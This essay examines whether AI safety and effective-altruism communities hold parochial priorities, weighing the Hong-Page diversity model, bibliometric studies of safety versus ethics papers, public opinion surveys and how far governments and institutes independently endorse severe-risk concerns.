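Even if background shapes priorities, critics need a further reason to think a more diverse community would choose better ones. A popular argument comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has a list of three step lengths between 1 and 12. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. In a group, the next agent starts where the last one stopped, so the group stops only when no member can find a higher value.

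Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best individual agents reached an average value of 92.56, while groups of ten randomly chosen agents reached 94.53. The best agents tended to use similar step lengths and so got stuck in the same places. This resembles the critics' worry that a group of similar people will share the same blind spots.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem that, for some group sizes, a random group of agents beats a group of top performers. It assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, that whenever one agent is stuck short of it another can find an improvement, and that a single agent is the best individual performer. In the proof, the random group is large enough to contain every type of agent, and the top performers come from a pool so large that they are all copies of the single best agent.

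In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson rejected both the theorem and the conclusions drawn from the simulation. She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because agents can pass back and forth between two equally good solutions without ever reaching a better one. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes the error, but she argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. If each face of a die represents an agent, 50 rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. Keeping the best 50 results from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the best agent. The first group does better because it has the best agent and five others. Employers don't face this choice, because they can't hire 50 copies of one applicant. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups built to be as diverse as possible. They did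 worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she attributed the original result to randomness, not diversity.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, partly defended Hong and Page. In their replication, random groups won on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes (sets of values for the points on the circle). They called the error in the theorem easy to work around, and answered Thompson's point about randomness by noting that some diverse groups regularly outperform random ones. But they also found that when the values are completely random, the best agent on one landscape is merely lucky and has no advantage on the next. When they gave neighboring points similar values, so that skill could carry over between landscapes, groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups.

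*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability beats diversity in a more realistic version of the theorem. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when.

Grim and colleagues define expertise as doing well on new problems of the same type. Some AI safety researchers can demonstrate this, for instance by repeatedly finding flaws in AI models. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting AI catastrophes, so the case for trusting a narrow group of specialists is weaker on that question.

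Hong and Page's result is about functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. They thought it plausible that race, gender, age and geography influence both, but cautioned that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust.

A larger obstacle to applying the model to cause prioritization is that all its agents use the same scale of value, so they all recognize an improvement when one of them finds it. People who disagree about whether to prioritize AI risk or malaria often disagree about the scale itself, such as how much a possible future person counts compared with a child alive now. New members with other backgrounds might change the community's aims, and Hong and Page's result gives no reason to think the new aims would be better.

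## Whether people and institutions outside share the priorities

The critics' third premise is that the communities neglect harms that matter to people outside them. Published research is a good place to look for such neglect because it shows what people work on.

### What safety researchers publish

For *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers into AI ethics, AI safety, the reliability of narrower systems, and everything else. It then reread the ethics and safety papers, dropped those that treated the subject only in passing, and coded the rest in detail. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years, 8 mention race and none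 names Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% mention direct harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

Part of this gap comes from how the papers were coded. Each paper got one label, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper on racist chatbots would usually have been labeled ethics and left out of the count of safety papers that mention race. The measure of harm is skewed too, because catastrophic risk alone did not count. An abstract about stopping AI from killing everyone could therefore be coded as mentioning no harm to people.

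Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions produce some of the result, but they also offer other evidence. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race describe racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. That may just reflect convention, since people who study discrimination have long called it bias. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers. This comparison doesn't depend on the labels, but it counts against machine learning in general as much as against safety.

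Their best examples are harms that safety methods themselves cause. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or the training that makes models better behaved, harmed speakers of African American English, and all of them presented the finding as ethics research. Safety researchers are well placed to notice such harms but have mostly left others to study them.

AI ethics papers grew from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, so the growth of AI safety research did not visibly crowd them out. At the machine-learning and language conferences, however, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. Paper counts also don't measure competition for funding and government attention.

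Most of the safety papers don't focus on extinction either. Nearly three quarters are about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) or alignment training. Only 28 papers (1.3%) are mainly about scheming by AI models, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or ways to control a model that resists its safeguards. Some interpretability researchers surely have extinction in mind, and the count leaves out preprints and company reports. Still, the typical safety paper is a technical study of how a model behaves, with almost as little about catastrophe as about race.

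How much the gap matters also depends on what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI belongs to the field. Under that definition, research on discrimination is safety research, and the gap is a division of labor within one field. They argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their work.

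AI safety and AI ethics researchers may be dividing the labor, but they rarely work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords to label the researchers who wrote 6,442 conference papers as safety, ethics or mixed, and linked those who had written together. Among those with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics researchers.

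Other results in the same study make the divide look smaller. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. The researchers also classed 51% of authors as mixed, though a single keyword from the other field was enough for that.

A lack of co-authorship could also result from either hostility or ordinary specialization. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four ways researchers deal with the divide: confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and building bridges. The first three would produce few joint papers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits the safety field with broadening in response to its critics, for instance into technical research on AI governance.

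### What the public worries about

The Transformer essay claims that women are over twice as concerned about AI as men, and that existential risk ranks last among AI worries in every demographic group. It attributes both claims to the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI.

The claim about women is roughly right. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the US and Europe, put the ratio at 2.2, though the announcement doesn't explain what the figure measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a similar Pew Research Center finding that American women were twice as likely as men to be concerned rather than excited about AI in daily life. In Sweden, Futurion (2026) found women much more pessimistic than men on almost every question, but women and men agreed about jobs.

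The claim about existential risk is overstated. Its source seems to be *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would move them to act. The 18 messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest overall, but it was "worst or second-worst" for most groups rather than last in all of them, and 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six.

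A test of messages also doesn't show which risks people worry about most. A father might dread extinction and still be more likely to sign a petition about chatbots that befriend children. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

Even so, most people don't share the communities' ranking. In Seismic's survey, the public placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which both the public and experts consider an AI catastrophe unlikely. By contrast, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential risk and AI safety communities gave a median estimate in early 2026 of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

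So the communities differ from almost everyone, not only from the groups they lack, which weakens the demographic explanation of their priorities. Women make up 18% of AI researchers, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so AI research as a whole is about as male as AI safety. Yet Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers suggests they are not concerned about that threat. If being a man in computing were enough to make someone fear extinction, the survey should have found the opposite. Selection by belief, and perhaps by temperament, probably sets the safety community apart. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that its members are unusually able to think about mass death and keep working.

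None of this helps the communities against the legitimacy objection, which gets stronger if even people who resemble their members would set other priorities.

Polls that include poorer countries mostly ask about AI in general, not about catastrophe. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew results from 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Concern was highest in the US, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil, where about half of adults were more concerned than excited. Futurism adds that about half of adults in countries such as Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Many people in poorer countries may therefore not have settled views on AI that anyone could be neglecting.

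Critics also can't assume that people in poorer countries care most about AI's present harms. At a 2025 event (transcript in Brookings, 2025), a speaker discussing the Pacific islands said that for the region AI safety means "controlling present damage", such as the water and energy that data centers use. But in an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, summarized by the Social Science Research Council, people in English-speaking countries and Western Europe were more likely than others to doubt that AI's benefits outweigh its environmental costs. An average over 32 countries is a poor guide to opinion on small islands threatened by rising seas, but it does suggest that a region's advocates can be as unrepresentative as AI safety researchers are.

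### Institutions beyond the community

Defenders also reply that governments and researchers around the world now take severe AI risks seriously, so the concern can't just be the outlook of a small group. The strength of this reply depends on whether the new supporters judged the risks for themselves.

Suppose an independent institute would make AI catastrophe a priority with probability 0.8 if the priority is sound and 0.4 if it is parochial. If the priority is initially given a 50% chance of being sound, one endorsement raises that chance to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67%. Three independent endorsements raise it to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³) ≈ 89%. If two of the three institutes copied the first, the chance stays at 67%.

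The UK government funds the AI Security Institute, so the institute can disagree with EA's funders without losing its budget. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists it as a funder of other people's research, alongside Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Its agenda covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, according to *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026). Criminal misuse is a typical government concern, but the rest closely matches the community's own list. The institute advertised many of its vacancies through the EA-linked 80,000 Hours, so many of its staff may have already shared the community's priorities when they joined.

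Ireri and colleagues are themselves a useful test case. Most of the nine authors work at African organizations, including the ILINA Program and an AI safety hub at the University of Cape Town. But they also have links to the established field. One lead author has a second post at Cambridge, and British and Canadian government bodies supported another author's contribution.

Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues kept the human toll but replaced the dollar figure with 5% of a country's GDP. In a $100 billion economy, that lowers the threshold to $5 billion, whereas the companies' threshold would exceed the country's entire annual output. The researchers argue that tests designed in the West can miss disasters that AI could cause where electricity, hospitals and government are already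 fragile. This is evidence that the field's standards were parochial in a way that outsiders could correct without giving up concern about severe risks.

They also asked whether Africa would face its own forms of misalignment, and concluded that Africa is more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere. Finding a distinctly African form would have strengthened their case for Africa-centric tests, so this conclusion deserves some weight. It supports the view that misalignment, at least, is a danger for everyone.

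The International AI Safety Report draws on a wider group. Its 2025 edition lists among its authors Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote "AI safety on whose terms?", and Chinasa Okolo, who wrote the Brookings criticism of Western-centered AI safety and later worked with Ireri and colleagues. The 2026 edition includes Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of China's best-known computer scientists. None of the four owes their career to EA. But the author list doesn't show who chose the questions, and readers disagree about how broad the report is. Roytburg and Miller complain that it largely neglects bias and fairness, while Silva and Oduro describe its definition of risk as broader than the one they took from AI developers.

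Chinese research in general depends less on EA money, but the counts of top-cited articles suggest that it also gives AI safety less weight.

Two appeals from November 2026 are weaker evidence of outside support than their prominence suggests. The Next Web reported that month that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ many safety researchers, but not the US or China. Al Jazeera reported that the UN Secretary-General had asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. His office had been in contact with the field's ideas for some time, because Cremer and Kemp found the idea of existential risk in an earlier UN report.

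Some governments heard the case for prioritizing severe risks and moved away from it. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) describes this shift. ("Global Majority" refers to the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania.) The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain centered on the safety of advanced models, while the 2025 summit in Paris emphasized innovation. A summit on Africa in Kigali that year focused on development and paid less attention to systemic risk. Wiaterek and colleagues think this is a mistake because poorer states have the fewest resources to absorb a shock, and they cite a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP. Their argument is reasonable, but they work for AI safety and governance organizations, so it is not an outside endorsement.

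### Persuasion or export?

Critics can answer that successful field-building would also produce this institutional spread. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. As people like this move into companies, universities and policy organizations, they carry the community's assumptions with them. Large grants from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund sped up the process in 2022, and the community outlasted the fund's collapse. On this account, institutes that share the same concern may not have reached it independently.

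Okolo (2025), in the Brookings essay *A new writing series*, argues that Western assumptions are built into the field's frameworks and tests, and that the global summits drew criticism for how they chose participants. The essay presents ILINA, AI Safety Asia, AI Safety Colombia and the safety institute that India launched in 2025 as part of the growing effort to diversify the field, not as outposts of the West. A group can be both, for example if it uses a reading list from Oxford but sets its own agenda.

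Someone's agreement with an argument they learned from others is still informative if they could have rejected it. Nearly everyone who believes that smoking causes cancer learned it from other people. Some of those who heard the argument for these priorities rejected or changed it. The governments in Paris and Kigali gave safety less weight, and Ireri and colleagues rewrote the definition of a catastrophe.

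The existence of AI safety groups around the world is weaker evidence of shared priorities if many people heard the arguments and were unconvinced. If 1,000 students in Nairobi attended a seminar on AI risk and 700 were persuaded, that would be impressive. If only 20 were, those 20 might still found a sincere and capable research group. Counting safety groups can't distinguish the two cases, because the count leaves out the students who weren't persuaded.
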